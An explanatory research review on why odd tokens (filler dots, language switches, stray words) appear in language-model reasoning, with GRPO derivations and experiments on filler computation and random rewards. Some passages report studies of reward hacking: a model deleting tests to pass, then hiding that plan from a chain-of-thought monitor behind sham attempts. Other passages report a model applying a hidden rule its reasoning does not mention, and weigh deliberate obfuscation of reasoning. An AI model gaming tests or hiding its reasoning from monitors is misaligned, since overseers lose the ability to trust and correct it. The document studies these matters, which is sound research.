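# Odd tokens in the reasoning of language models: selected because they help, or surviving as noise?

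## What counts as an odd token, and what would it mean for training to select it?

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before they answer it. Some of this writing switches between languages, repeats stray words, uses private abbreviations or turns into gibberish. In some experiments, models answer questions better after a run of meaningless symbols. Researchers disagree about whether training selects such patterns because they improve the final answer, or whether the patterns persist because nothing in training removes them.

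The simplest example is a row of dots. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" to DeepSeek V3, a large open-weights model. When it had to answer at once, with no written reasoning, it got 54% right. With a hundred or more dots between the question and the answer, it got about 72% right. Other odd tokens are switches between languages. In the middle of an English geometry derivation, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scaled a height by "the ratio of相似 triangles", where the two Chinese characters mean "similar". *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) collected many such switches, most of them from Chinese into English. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 wrote: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow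 illusions illusions marinade". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), quotes that line from a study of scheming in AI models.

An odd token is a token in a model's written reasoning that does not serve as ordinary language there. The dots are a type of odd token called filler, which *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) defines as a fixed sequence that is the same for every question and so carries no information about any of them. Brauer and colleagues supplied the dots themselves, but models also produce dots without being asked. A commenter on 1a3orn's post points to tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 contained many blocks of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long.

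### Tokens, forward passes and rewards

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. The same word can take a different number of tokens in different languages. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" takes one token in QwQ-32B-Preview, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two.

To choose the next token, the model does a forward pass, which is one run through a fixed stack of layers (94 in Qwen3-235B, another Alibaba model). At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In making its update, a layer can also use the numbers at earlier positions, which is called attention. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

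A hard question therefore gets no more layers than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps is a way around this limit, because each written result becomes input for every later pass. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Later positions can attend to the numbers computed at a token's position, so even a dot can be useful. Brauer and colleagues measured attention in one of DeepSeek V3's middle layers. Without dots, 15.8% of the attention from the answer went directly to the question, compared with 3–4% when dots were placed between them. Much of the attention went to the dots instead, which had themselves attended to the question.

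Models first learn to write by imitation. At every position in the training text, training makes the token that comes next more likely. Human-written solutions seldom contain odd tokens, so imitation makes them less likely. Outcome-only reinforcement learning has no such text to copy. The model writes its own chain of thought, a program checks the final answer, and how the chain of thought reads doesn't affect the reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained R1-Zero in nearly this way, but added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. The company skipped the usual round of imitation before reinforcement learning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's reasoning improved a great deal, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

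The reward covers a whole output. Every token in a successful attempt becomes a little likelier, including tokens that merely happened to be there.

### Useful now, or selected earlier?

A token is useful if it raises the chance of a correct answer, whether through its meaning or through the computation at its position. An experimenter can test this in the finished model by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. A token is selected if it became more frequent in training because it raised reward. Testing this requires examining the training run to see whether the token became more frequent and whether it caused the extra reward. Usefulness and selection can each occur without the other, so one can't be inferred from the other.

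The dots help DeepSeek V3, but training did not select them. They raised its accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, even though the model had not gone through reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Its ability to use the dots is a by-product of other training.

Language mixing may be both useful and selected, but the evidence is inconclusive. Li and colleagues examined successive checkpoints of a small model during reinforcement learning and found that mixing increased, and that mixed-language answers scored better than single-language answers to the same question. This does not show that mixing caused the higher scores. When they restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination.

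*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post by Caleb Biddulph (2025), gives the best illustration of a pattern that was selected and has since stopped being useful. It discusses an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests, and penalised it whenever a monitor detected it mentioning this plan. The model came to write long, apparently earnest attempts at the problem, and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that these attempts had once helped the model solve the problem honestly, and that they persisted after they stopped being useful. Because of the penalty, the training was not outcome-only.

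Some odd tokens are neither useful nor selected. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, produced long stretches of gibberish. When nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the tests through a different hosting company in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the gibberish almost disappeared and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. The most likely cause is a faulty set-up at the original host, and in that case the gibberish did not come from training.

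### Four explanations

An odd token may be shorthand, a word or sign whose meaning a patient reader could learn. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's training. The words became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be overseeing or grading the model. Such a gradual change in a word's meaning is called semantic drift. A Chinese word in an English derivation can also be shorthand, if it is shorter or more exact than the English one.

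An odd token may instead give the model a place to compute. The layers can do work at the extra position that a later position uses, and it hardly matters which token fills it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small models can learn to use filler tokens this way, given training designed for it. One commenter on 1a3orn's post wonders whether o3's repeated words might have lost their meaning during training and now serve the same purpose.

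A vestigial token is one that training reinforced even though it doesn't help the finished model reach its answer. Biddulph argues that reinforcement learning rewards whatever accompanied success. Some vestigial text never helped and was just present in successful attempts, while other text, like the sham programming attempts, helped at an earlier stage. So a vestigial token may or may not have been selected because it helped, and we can tell which only from the training record.

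The remaining possibility is a malfunction, either in training or in serving (running the finished model for users). DeepSeek-AI found that in the last stage of training R1, a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, led to incoherent text. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that a misconfigured server in August 2025 occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, which put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. A reader who saw only the replies might have mistaken this serving fault for language mixing.

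These explanations predict different results when an experimenter deletes the token, puts something neutral in its place, or trains the model again without it.

| Explanation | Delete it | Replace it with something neutral | Retrain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls, perhaps sharply | Accuracy falls about as far, because the meaning is gone | Some loss, or longer chains of thought in which ordinary words carry the same content |
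| Place to compute | Accuracy falls | Little loss if the replacement is equally long | Loss if the chain of thought gets shorter; little if ordinary text fills the same positions |
| Vestigial token | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | No loss |
| Malfunction | No loss, perhaps a gain | No loss, perhaps a gain | No loss, perhaps a gain; moving to a sound server cures a serving fault without retraining |

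### Why the tests are harder than they look

Deletion is the easiest test to run, but its results are also the easiest to misread. If an experimenter removes the chain of thought from a model that has always written one before answering, the model may do worse only because the edited text is unlike its training text. A loss with this cause alone is called a familiarity effect.

Biddulph describes a model that had learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians, while its written reasoning often discussed other things. Biddulph predicted that the reasoning was vestigial and that the model could apply the rule in a single forward pass. With its reasoning, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Andy Arditi, a researcher who had worked on the original experiment, forced it to give its recommendation immediately, it followed the rule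 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph attributes the remaining gap to unfamiliar input. That is possible, since changing the prompt alone recovered almost eight points. But the other eighteen points are also what one would expect if the reasoning helped the model apply the rule, and because the task has only two possible answers, some of the 81.3% could be correct by chance.

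Replacing reasoning with other tokens helps to separate the two readings. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, a model wrote reasoning for two questions in turn, and only the answer to the second counted. Deleting the reasoning for the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%, which on its own would suggest that the reasoning was slightly useful. But putting a single random token in its place recovered all of the lost accuracy. One token can hardly replace the content of a passage or the computation spread over its many positions, and the researchers conclude that the model relied only on something being in that slot.

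The choice of replacement matters too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a test that replaced the model's chain of thought with one of similar length from a different question. On average, the probability of the model's original answer fell in every model tested. If the chains had only given the model room to compute, the swap should not have lowered that probability. The result therefore counts against that explanation for whole chains, but it is weaker evidence about any odd tokens within them. The replacement is also not neutral, because reasoning about another question can mislead the model.

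Models perform better with some kinds of meaningless filler than with others. Brauer and colleagues got similar gains from dots, counting and the alphabet in order, but scrambled versions of the sequences did roughly ten points worse. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the kinds that hurt most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped most when it contained five or ten. A drop in performance after one neutral replacement is therefore weak evidence that the original token had a meaning, and testing several replacements gives better evidence.

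A harmless replacement also doesn't prove that the model was computing anything about the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests, filler still helped when they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. Those positions had no access to the question, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a shift in where attention went. Brauer and colleagues checked more directly by copying the stored numbers at 100 dot positions from one question into another with the same sum to do but a different fact to recall. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of tokens by likelihood, so in that task, at least, the dots held something specific to the question.

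Retraining a model without the pattern avoids familiarity effects, because the model has time to adapt. But it takes a lot of compute and changes more than one thing. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with an added reward for keeping to the language of the question, performance dropped slightly. This could be because mixing languages had served as useful shorthand, or because training for a second goal tends to reduce performance on the first.

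### How 1a3orn divides the field

1a3orn's typology lists six causes, which can operate together, for the strange text that appears after long reinforcement learning. One of them, "new better language", is close to shorthand. 1a3orn adds a way to test for it without editing the text. If the odd words work as a language, their frequencies should follow the same regular curve, from very common to very rare, that human languages share. Another cause, "spandrels", is close to vestigial tokens. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where it means features that arise as by-products. 1a3orn compares spandrels to red socks that an athlete happened to wear while winning and has worn to important games ever since, though they never helped. Biddulph's vestigial reasoning is a broader category because it also includes text that once helped.

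"Context refresh" is the explanation in the list closest to the idea that odd tokens give the model a place to compute. A model stuck on one approach writes a stretch of nonsense, which pushes that approach further back in the context and makes a new one more likely. The nonsense helps even though it isn't reasoning. It should come in large chunks, and removing it should do some harm. Neutral text of the same length should work equally well, so neither deletion nor replacement can distinguish a refresh from hidden computation. A transplant could, because nonsense that only refreshes the context should not hold results specific to the question.

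1a3orn lists "deliberate obfuscation", in which a model garbles its text to hide its reasoning from people, as a possible explanation but does not find it credible. If it were true, odd words should be more common where a human is likely to be checking. But "marinade" is about 8,300 times as common in o3's reasoning on dull science puzzles as in ordinary text, and only about 6,900 times as common on puzzles about AI alignment. Obfuscated text that still carries the reasoning would also give the same results as shorthand on all three tests.

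"Natural drift" is a random walk away from human language with no gain in efficiency. Biddulph favours something like it for o3's stray words, asking in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* why an efficient code would repeat the same word several times in a row. Drift explains how a word spread, but not whether it is useful. A word that took on a new sense at random can still carry that sense, and the model then depends on a token that training never selected. The last cause, "conflicting shards", is a clash between routines that the model learned separately. It counts as a malfunction of training and should show up mainly on unusual questions. All six causes concern the model itself, so they don't include serving faults.

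1a3orn sorts the causes on a chart by whether the strange text is useful and whether it amounts to thought. The chart has no axis for selection, and a token's position on it may change during training. 1a3orn suggests that a stray word could begin as an accident, become more common because it happens to break up repetitive reasoning, and end up as part of an efficient private vocabulary. A deletion test on the finished model would then show that the word is useful, but not how it came to be used.

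## How can rewarding only the answer spread tokens that do nothing?

A useless token could become common because of how training applies the score for a whole answer to the tokens in it. Reinforcement learning for language models usually does this with a policy gradient, where the "policy" is the model's probabilities for what to write next. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that tokens from high-scoring answers become more likely and tokens from low-scoring answers become less likely.

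### From one score to every token

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.
2. A program scores each answer, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage. If all the answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.
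4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The optimiser pushes the token's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

The last step is deliberately crude. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come. DeepSeekMath dropped this network because it takes a lot of memory and compute, and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, so that a token gets credit only for its own step and later ones. With outcome-only reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it is a "wait" that rescued the derivation or a stray "marinade" two lines later.

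### The push on one optional word

Equal advantages don't mean that both words spread equally. Suppose that at one point in its reasoning a model either writes a certain word or leaves it out. It writes the word with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single adjustable number. Let R1 be the expected reward when the model writes the word and R0 the expected reward when it doesn't. The overall expected reward is

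J = p·R1 + (1 − p)·R0.

When θ changes slightly, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of expected reward is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R1 − R0).

The average push that training gives a word is the covariance between the word's appearance and the reward, a measure of how much the two vary together. Let X be 1 when the word appears and 0 when it doesn't, and let R be the reward. If the word appears with probability p, and the average reward is R1 with it and R0 without it, the covariance is E[XR] − E[X]·E[R] = p·R1 − p·(p·R1 + (1 − p)·R0), which simplifies to p(1 − p)(R1 − R0). A word with no effect on the reward has R1 = R0, so its expected push is zero. This still holds when GRPO normalizes rewards by their mean and standard deviation, because a word unrelated to the rewards is also unrelated to the advantages computed from them.

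The covariance here reflects a causal effect, not just a correlation. Given the text so far, the software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so each choice is a small randomised experiment. R1 − R0 is the causal effect of writing the word at that point, including its effect on everything the model writes afterwards. For example, a word that appears mostly after good derivations is correlated with success across all answers. But if answers without it succeed just as often at the points where it can appear, the average push is zero.

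The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model writes the word half the time, but about 0.001 when it writes the word once in a thousand times. A helpful word that the model almost never writes therefore spreads very slowly. Most odd tokens start out rare, so something other than their usefulness may have to make them more common before reward can select them.

### A lucky word in a group of eight

Real training uses small groups of answers, so a useless word can get a large push by luck. If 5 of 8 answers are correct, the mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.775, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29.

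If a useless word appears in 4 of the correct answers and 1 of the wrong ones, each answer with the word contributes (1 − p) times its advantage to the push, and each answer without it contributes −p times its advantage. Because the eight advantages add up to zero, the total is the sum of the advantages of the answers with the word, which is 4 × 0.775 − 1.29, or about +1.8. The total is positive, so this group makes the word more common even though the word did nothing.

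Other groups make the word less common. A word can appear in 5 of the 8 answers in 56 ways, and if it has no effect, all 56 are equally likely.

| Where the word appears | Ways out of 56 | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 0 wrong | 1 | +3.87 |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong | 15 | +1.81 |
| 3 correct, 2 wrong | 30 | −0.26 |
| 2 correct, 3 wrong | 10 | −2.32 |

The average over all 56 is exactly zero, as the derivation requires, but a typical push is about 1.5 per group. Lucky and unlucky pushes partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of groups, while a real effect grows in proportion to the number of groups. After 10,000 groups like this one, luck would typically have moved a useless word by about 150 units in either direction. A word that raised the success rate by five percentage points would have gained about 1,700 units if its frequency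 had stayed the same. Luck can matter early in training and for rare words, but it is a poor explanation for a word that keeps spreading through a long run.

Noise alone can also make a rare, useless word slightly more common on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the average effect of random rewards on a choice between two options. The choice tends to become more lopsided if both options have probabilities between about 18% and 82%. Outside that range, as when one option is a rare word, it tends to become more even. The effect is small because it is proportional to the square of the step size, and training steps are small.

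### What else spreads a useless token, or keeps it

A real model uses the same weights in every context, rather than a separate θ for each word in each position. So if "wait" helps in algebra, the update that makes it more likely there also makes it more likely on questions where it does nothing. Similarly, an update that favours terse notes over full sentences may make other features of terse notes more likely, whether or not they help. The derivation shows only that updates from a useless token's own position don't change its probability on average. Updates from other positions could still push that probability steadily in one direction, and unlike chance effects, these pushes need not cancel out. This seems to be the most important way a useless token could spread.

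Length normalisation can also spread tokens that do nothing. GRPO as DeepSeekMath defined it divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. In a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −1.29, each token's share is −0.00129. If the same answer were padded to 2,000 tokens, each share would be half that. Padding therefore weakens the penalty on each token in a wrong answer and the reinforcement of each token in a correct one. The two effects cancel if the model pads both equally, but if it pads mainly when it is already stuck, padding becomes more common without ever improving an answer. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation to make models use fewer tokens.

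Developers also tend to take several optimisation steps on one batch of answers, because writing the answers is slow. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 16 steps per batch in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, so the last step used answers from a model that was 15 updates out of date. To correct for this, GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO also clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the correction is only partial. If developers go over the same answers more than once, as DeepSeekMath's algorithm permits, one lucky coincidence counts each time.

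Clipping favours tokens the model already uses often. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by 20% of its starting value, clipping stops that batch from pushing it further. A token at 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. If anything, this slows the spread of a rare odd token. Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, which raises the limit from 20% to 28% and so gives rare tokens a little more room.

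Finally, unlike imitation, an outcome-only reward does not favour ordinary English. If a useless word becomes common for whatever reason, nothing in the reward would make it rare again.

### What pushes back

Developers can add such a force. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β, the push on the optional word becomes

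p(1 − p)[(R1 − R0) − β(θ − θ_ref)],

where θ_ref is the reference model's value of θ. For a useless word only the penalty remains, and it pulls the word back to its original frequency. A useful word settles where its benefit balances the penalty. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04. At that strength, a word that raises the success rate by five points would settle at about 3.5 times its original odds, or higher if one includes the division by the standard deviation.

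Many later training runs have no such pull. DAPO drops the KL penalty, and both Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained without it. Even with a penalty, drift can become permanent. In the iterative version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath, the current model periodically replaces the reference model, and the penalty then discourages the model from losing any odd habits it has picked up.

If a length penalty subtracts c from the reward for each token, the push on the optional word becomes p(1 − p)(R1 − R0 − c). Training then steadily reduces the probability of useless words and of words whose benefit is smaller than c. A length penalty should therefore remove padding and encourage shorthand, such as a private sign that replaces five ordinary words. Developers can also reward readable text directly, as DeepSeek-AI did when it trained R1 with an added reward for keeping to one language.

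In the discussion under Caleb Biddulph's post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one commenter similarly guesses that adding a strong length penalty to an otherwise outcome-only reward would remove most useless reasoning, at least on familiar kinds of input. Biddulph agrees that this would probably work, but advises against it because the model might learn to hide more of its reasoning in fewer tokens. Neither offers an experiment. Biddulph also suggests that some training runs have an unintended length penalty. For example, OpenAI's test-deleting model left out words like "the" and "is", perhaps because answers that ran out of room or time earned no reward.

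### Does the derivation support vestigial reasoning?

The derivation partly supports Biddulph's claim that reinforcement learning rewards whatever accompanied success. Training changes a token's probability according to how the token covaries with reward, and nothing in this favours brevity. But because the model picks each token at random given the text so far, a token that keeps covarying with reward at a given point must be affecting the reward. Text that never helped can still spread through luck, shared weights or length normalisation.

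Biddulph's best example of text that never helped, from the loan-application study, did help the model at one stage of training. The researchers tried different hidden rules. After training, the model tended to mention an attribute such as income more if mentioning it had gone along with correct decisions before training, and less if it had gone along with wrong ones. Suppose the rule is to approve only applicants whose net income is below zero. A model that brings up income will usually favour applicants with a high income, and so get the decision wrong. It does better if it discusses the applicant's master's degree instead. Biddulph says that such reasoning doesn't help the model, but training selected it because, at that stage, it made a correct decision more likely than the reasoning the model would otherwise have written.

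The written reasoning could become vestigial afterwards. Biddulph describes a race between two ways of applying the rule, one in writing and one within a single forward pass. Once the forward pass alone gives the right decision, R1 equals R0, and the push on the written reasoning drops to zero but doesn't become negative, so the reasoning stays as it was. High accuracy also weakens the training signal. In a GRPO run at the loan model's final accuracy of 99.5%, about 96% of groups of eight would contain only correct answers, and the model would learn nothing from them.

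The reasoning as a whole could also survive because the model always writes it. The prompt in *Do models say what they learn?*, the original report on the loan experiment, included an instruction to write a block of reasoning before the recommendation. If a model always writes this block, p = 1 and the factor p(1 − p) is zero. Training then includes no decisions made without reasoning for comparison, so it does not discourage the reasoning even if it is useless. The model had therefore probably never practised recommending at once. This fits Biddulph's view that unfamiliar input lowered its accuracy when Arditi made it do so.

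The same factor may explain the sham programming attempts. The model might have earned just as much reward by deleting the tests immediately and without comment. But Biddulph supposes that it rarely or never started this way, and training can't reinforce an approach that the model doesn't try.

### Where the push is large

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, found that learning is spread unevenly over the text even when every token in an answer gets the same advantage. They measured the entropy at each position in over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy is high when the model has several plausible next tokens and near zero when it is almost certain. It was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words like "wait", "however"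 and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

The researchers then trained models with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch, and compared them with models that learned from every token.

| Model | Test | All tokens | Top 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 63.5% |
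| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 45.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.4% | 26.3% |

Training on the other 80% alone did much worse. The factor p(1 − p) is part of the explanation. In a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.01 means that the model gives one of them a probability of about 99.87%, which makes p(1 − p) about 190 times smaller than in an even choice. The random part of the push shrinks only about 14 times, so updates at near-certain positions carry little signal for the noise they add. Wang and colleagues prefer another explanation for the gains in the larger models, which is that leaving out these positions kept the models' choices more varied, so they explored more approaches.

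A shared advantage is therefore a less serious problem than it seems, because it barely changes the probabilities of most tokens, and learning is concentrated at positions where several tokens are plausible. Entropy depends on the position, not on the word that fills it. A stray word would therefore be left out of the 20% training if another word had almost all the probability at that position, but at an open position it would be trained on just as "however" would. Wang and colleagues didn't count odd tokens, so whether their method reduces them is unknown. With their method, the average answer over six mathematics benchmarks grew from about 5,850 to 7,230 tokens for the 32B model, and from about 4,750 to 7,630 for the 14B model.

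### Rewards from a coin toss

Training with random rewards directly tests how much can spread without help from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the check on the answer with a coin toss, so no token could affect the reward. But the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the required box raised it by 13.8.

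Much of the gain came from the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and eventually in 95.6% with random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without (the paper's introduction gives 28.0%). Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

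So a pattern can spread widely in training, and be useful, without the reward having selected it. A second run with random rewards would be a good control for any claim that an odd token became more common because it helped. If the token spreads just as much in that run, rewarding correct answers isn't what made it spread. The run with correct rewards also differed in that the use of code rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

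Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping explained why random rewards raised accuracy and the use of code. With random rewards the average advantage is zero, but the average update may not be, because clipping cuts off only some updates. Clipping favours what the model already does often, so it could strengthen the model's habit of writing Python. When they removed clipping, accuracy and the use of code no longer rose reliably, although single runs drifted up or down by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in their first version but named clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

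Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They argue that clipping makes the model more deterministic, which may or may not help, and that whether random rewards raise accuracy depends on how strong the model already is on the training problems. The accuracy of a Llama model trained on R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed at around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when they trained it on harder problems.

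Some of the gain may come from recalling answers rather than reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so Qwen had very likely seen the problems before. On a benchmark it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewards other than correct labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

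The starting accuracy is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's accuracy considerably. Part of the 21.4-point gain may therefore only make up for a poor prompt.

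Memorised problems are unlikely to explain all of these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, which left the models no problems to recall. When each string of tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, a version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems, although Shao and colleagues had found little benefit from spurious rewards in that model family. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently, the instruction drew out habits that the models already had, and random updates strengthened some of them. This can explain the spread of a habit that is common from the start, such as writing Python, but the spread of a word that the model has almost never written is harder to explain, because random rewards have so few instances of it to reinforce.

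## What can a meaningless token compute, in principle?

A meaningless token, such as a dot, can still be useful even if it spread through training by accident. The model runs all its layers at the dot, just as it does at any other token, and later positions can attend to the results. If the dot comes after the question, each layer can attend to the whole question. The model can also do different work at each of a hundred identical dots, because it has information about each dot's position.

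It helps that the dots come after the question, because they give the model extra positions where it can use the whole question. Attention reaches only backwards, so the model processes the first words of a long question without any information about how the question ends.

### More width, but no more depth

At a dot, layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 5 or later layers computed there. In Qwen3-235B, information from the question passes through at most 94 layers on its way to the answer, with or without a thousand dots. The dots add width (more computation in parallel) but not depth (more steps in sequence).

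Writing out results does add depth, because each result enters the first layer of every later pass. After ten written tokens, a result can have gone through the whole stack of layers eleven times. A dot doesn't add depth this way, because it is the same token whatever the last layer computed.

Extra width is enough for a task that splits into independent checks, such as finding whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100. The model can check one pair at each dot. Following a ball in a shell game is different, because what each swap does to the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. Suppose the ball starts under cup 1, and the player swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4. The ball goes to 3, then to 4, then back to 1. Anyone who missed the first swap would think the second didn't move the ball, and would guess cup 4 at the end.

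The line between the two kinds of task is blurry. One person can combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement without knowing where the ball is, while another combines the next two. If enough people merge neighbouring pairs at the same time in each round, eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight, and 1,024 swaps take ten. Extra width can reduce the depth a task needs, although the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps. Width can also help when each step of a serial task contains parallel work. If spreading a step over many dots lets the model finish it in three layers rather than six, the model has three layers left for the next step.

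### A 3SUM problem by hand

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested whether a model can learn to use dots this way. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero. The model has to add digit by digit and drop the carries, so 73 + 27 is 90 rather than 100. Take the list 01, 10, 73, 27. It has six pairs, so six dots are enough:

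| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third number needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 + 10 | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | 01 + 73 | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | 01 + 27 | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | 10 + 73 | 83 | 27 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 + 27 | 37 | 73 | Yes |
| 6 | 73 + 27 | 90 | 10 | Yes |

In one layer, the model fetches a different pair of numbers at each dot and adds them. In the next, it searches the list for the number that would bring each sum to zero. The position that produces the answer then attends to all six dots and gives "True" if any of them has a match. In this example three dots did, all for the triple 10, 73 and 27. One dot per pair is still enough for a list of 12 numbers, which has 220 triples but only 66 pairs, because attention can search the whole list for the third number.

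The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. Half the examples had dots between the list and the answer, and half had the pair sums written out. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model scored 100% with dots. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, which the researchers describe as near chance, even though it made five times as many passes through the data. On lists of six numbers, models could learn the task with or without dots.

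To test whether the dots held intermediate results, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model had trained on lists of 14 numbers with 184 dots, about two for each of the 91 pairs. Its accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. On an easier version of the task that a model could solve without any dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

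In the companion task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of numbers that add up to zero. Every digit in the input is shifted by some amount, and only the last token of the question identifies which of ten sets of shifts applies, so the model can't undo the shifts at earlier positions. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without filler and 95.1% with the original numbers written out. The filler repeated the shifted numbers with dots in between. This added no information, but it put each number next to a free position, so the result is weaker evidence for what dots alone can do.

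### Why the models needed written sums

The models learned to use dots only because half their training examples had the pair sums written out. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The final answer gave too little guidance about what to compute at each of 184 positions. Written sums provide a target at every position, which is called dense supervision. Each sum depends only on the question, so the model can compute the same sums at the same positions when they hold dots instead.

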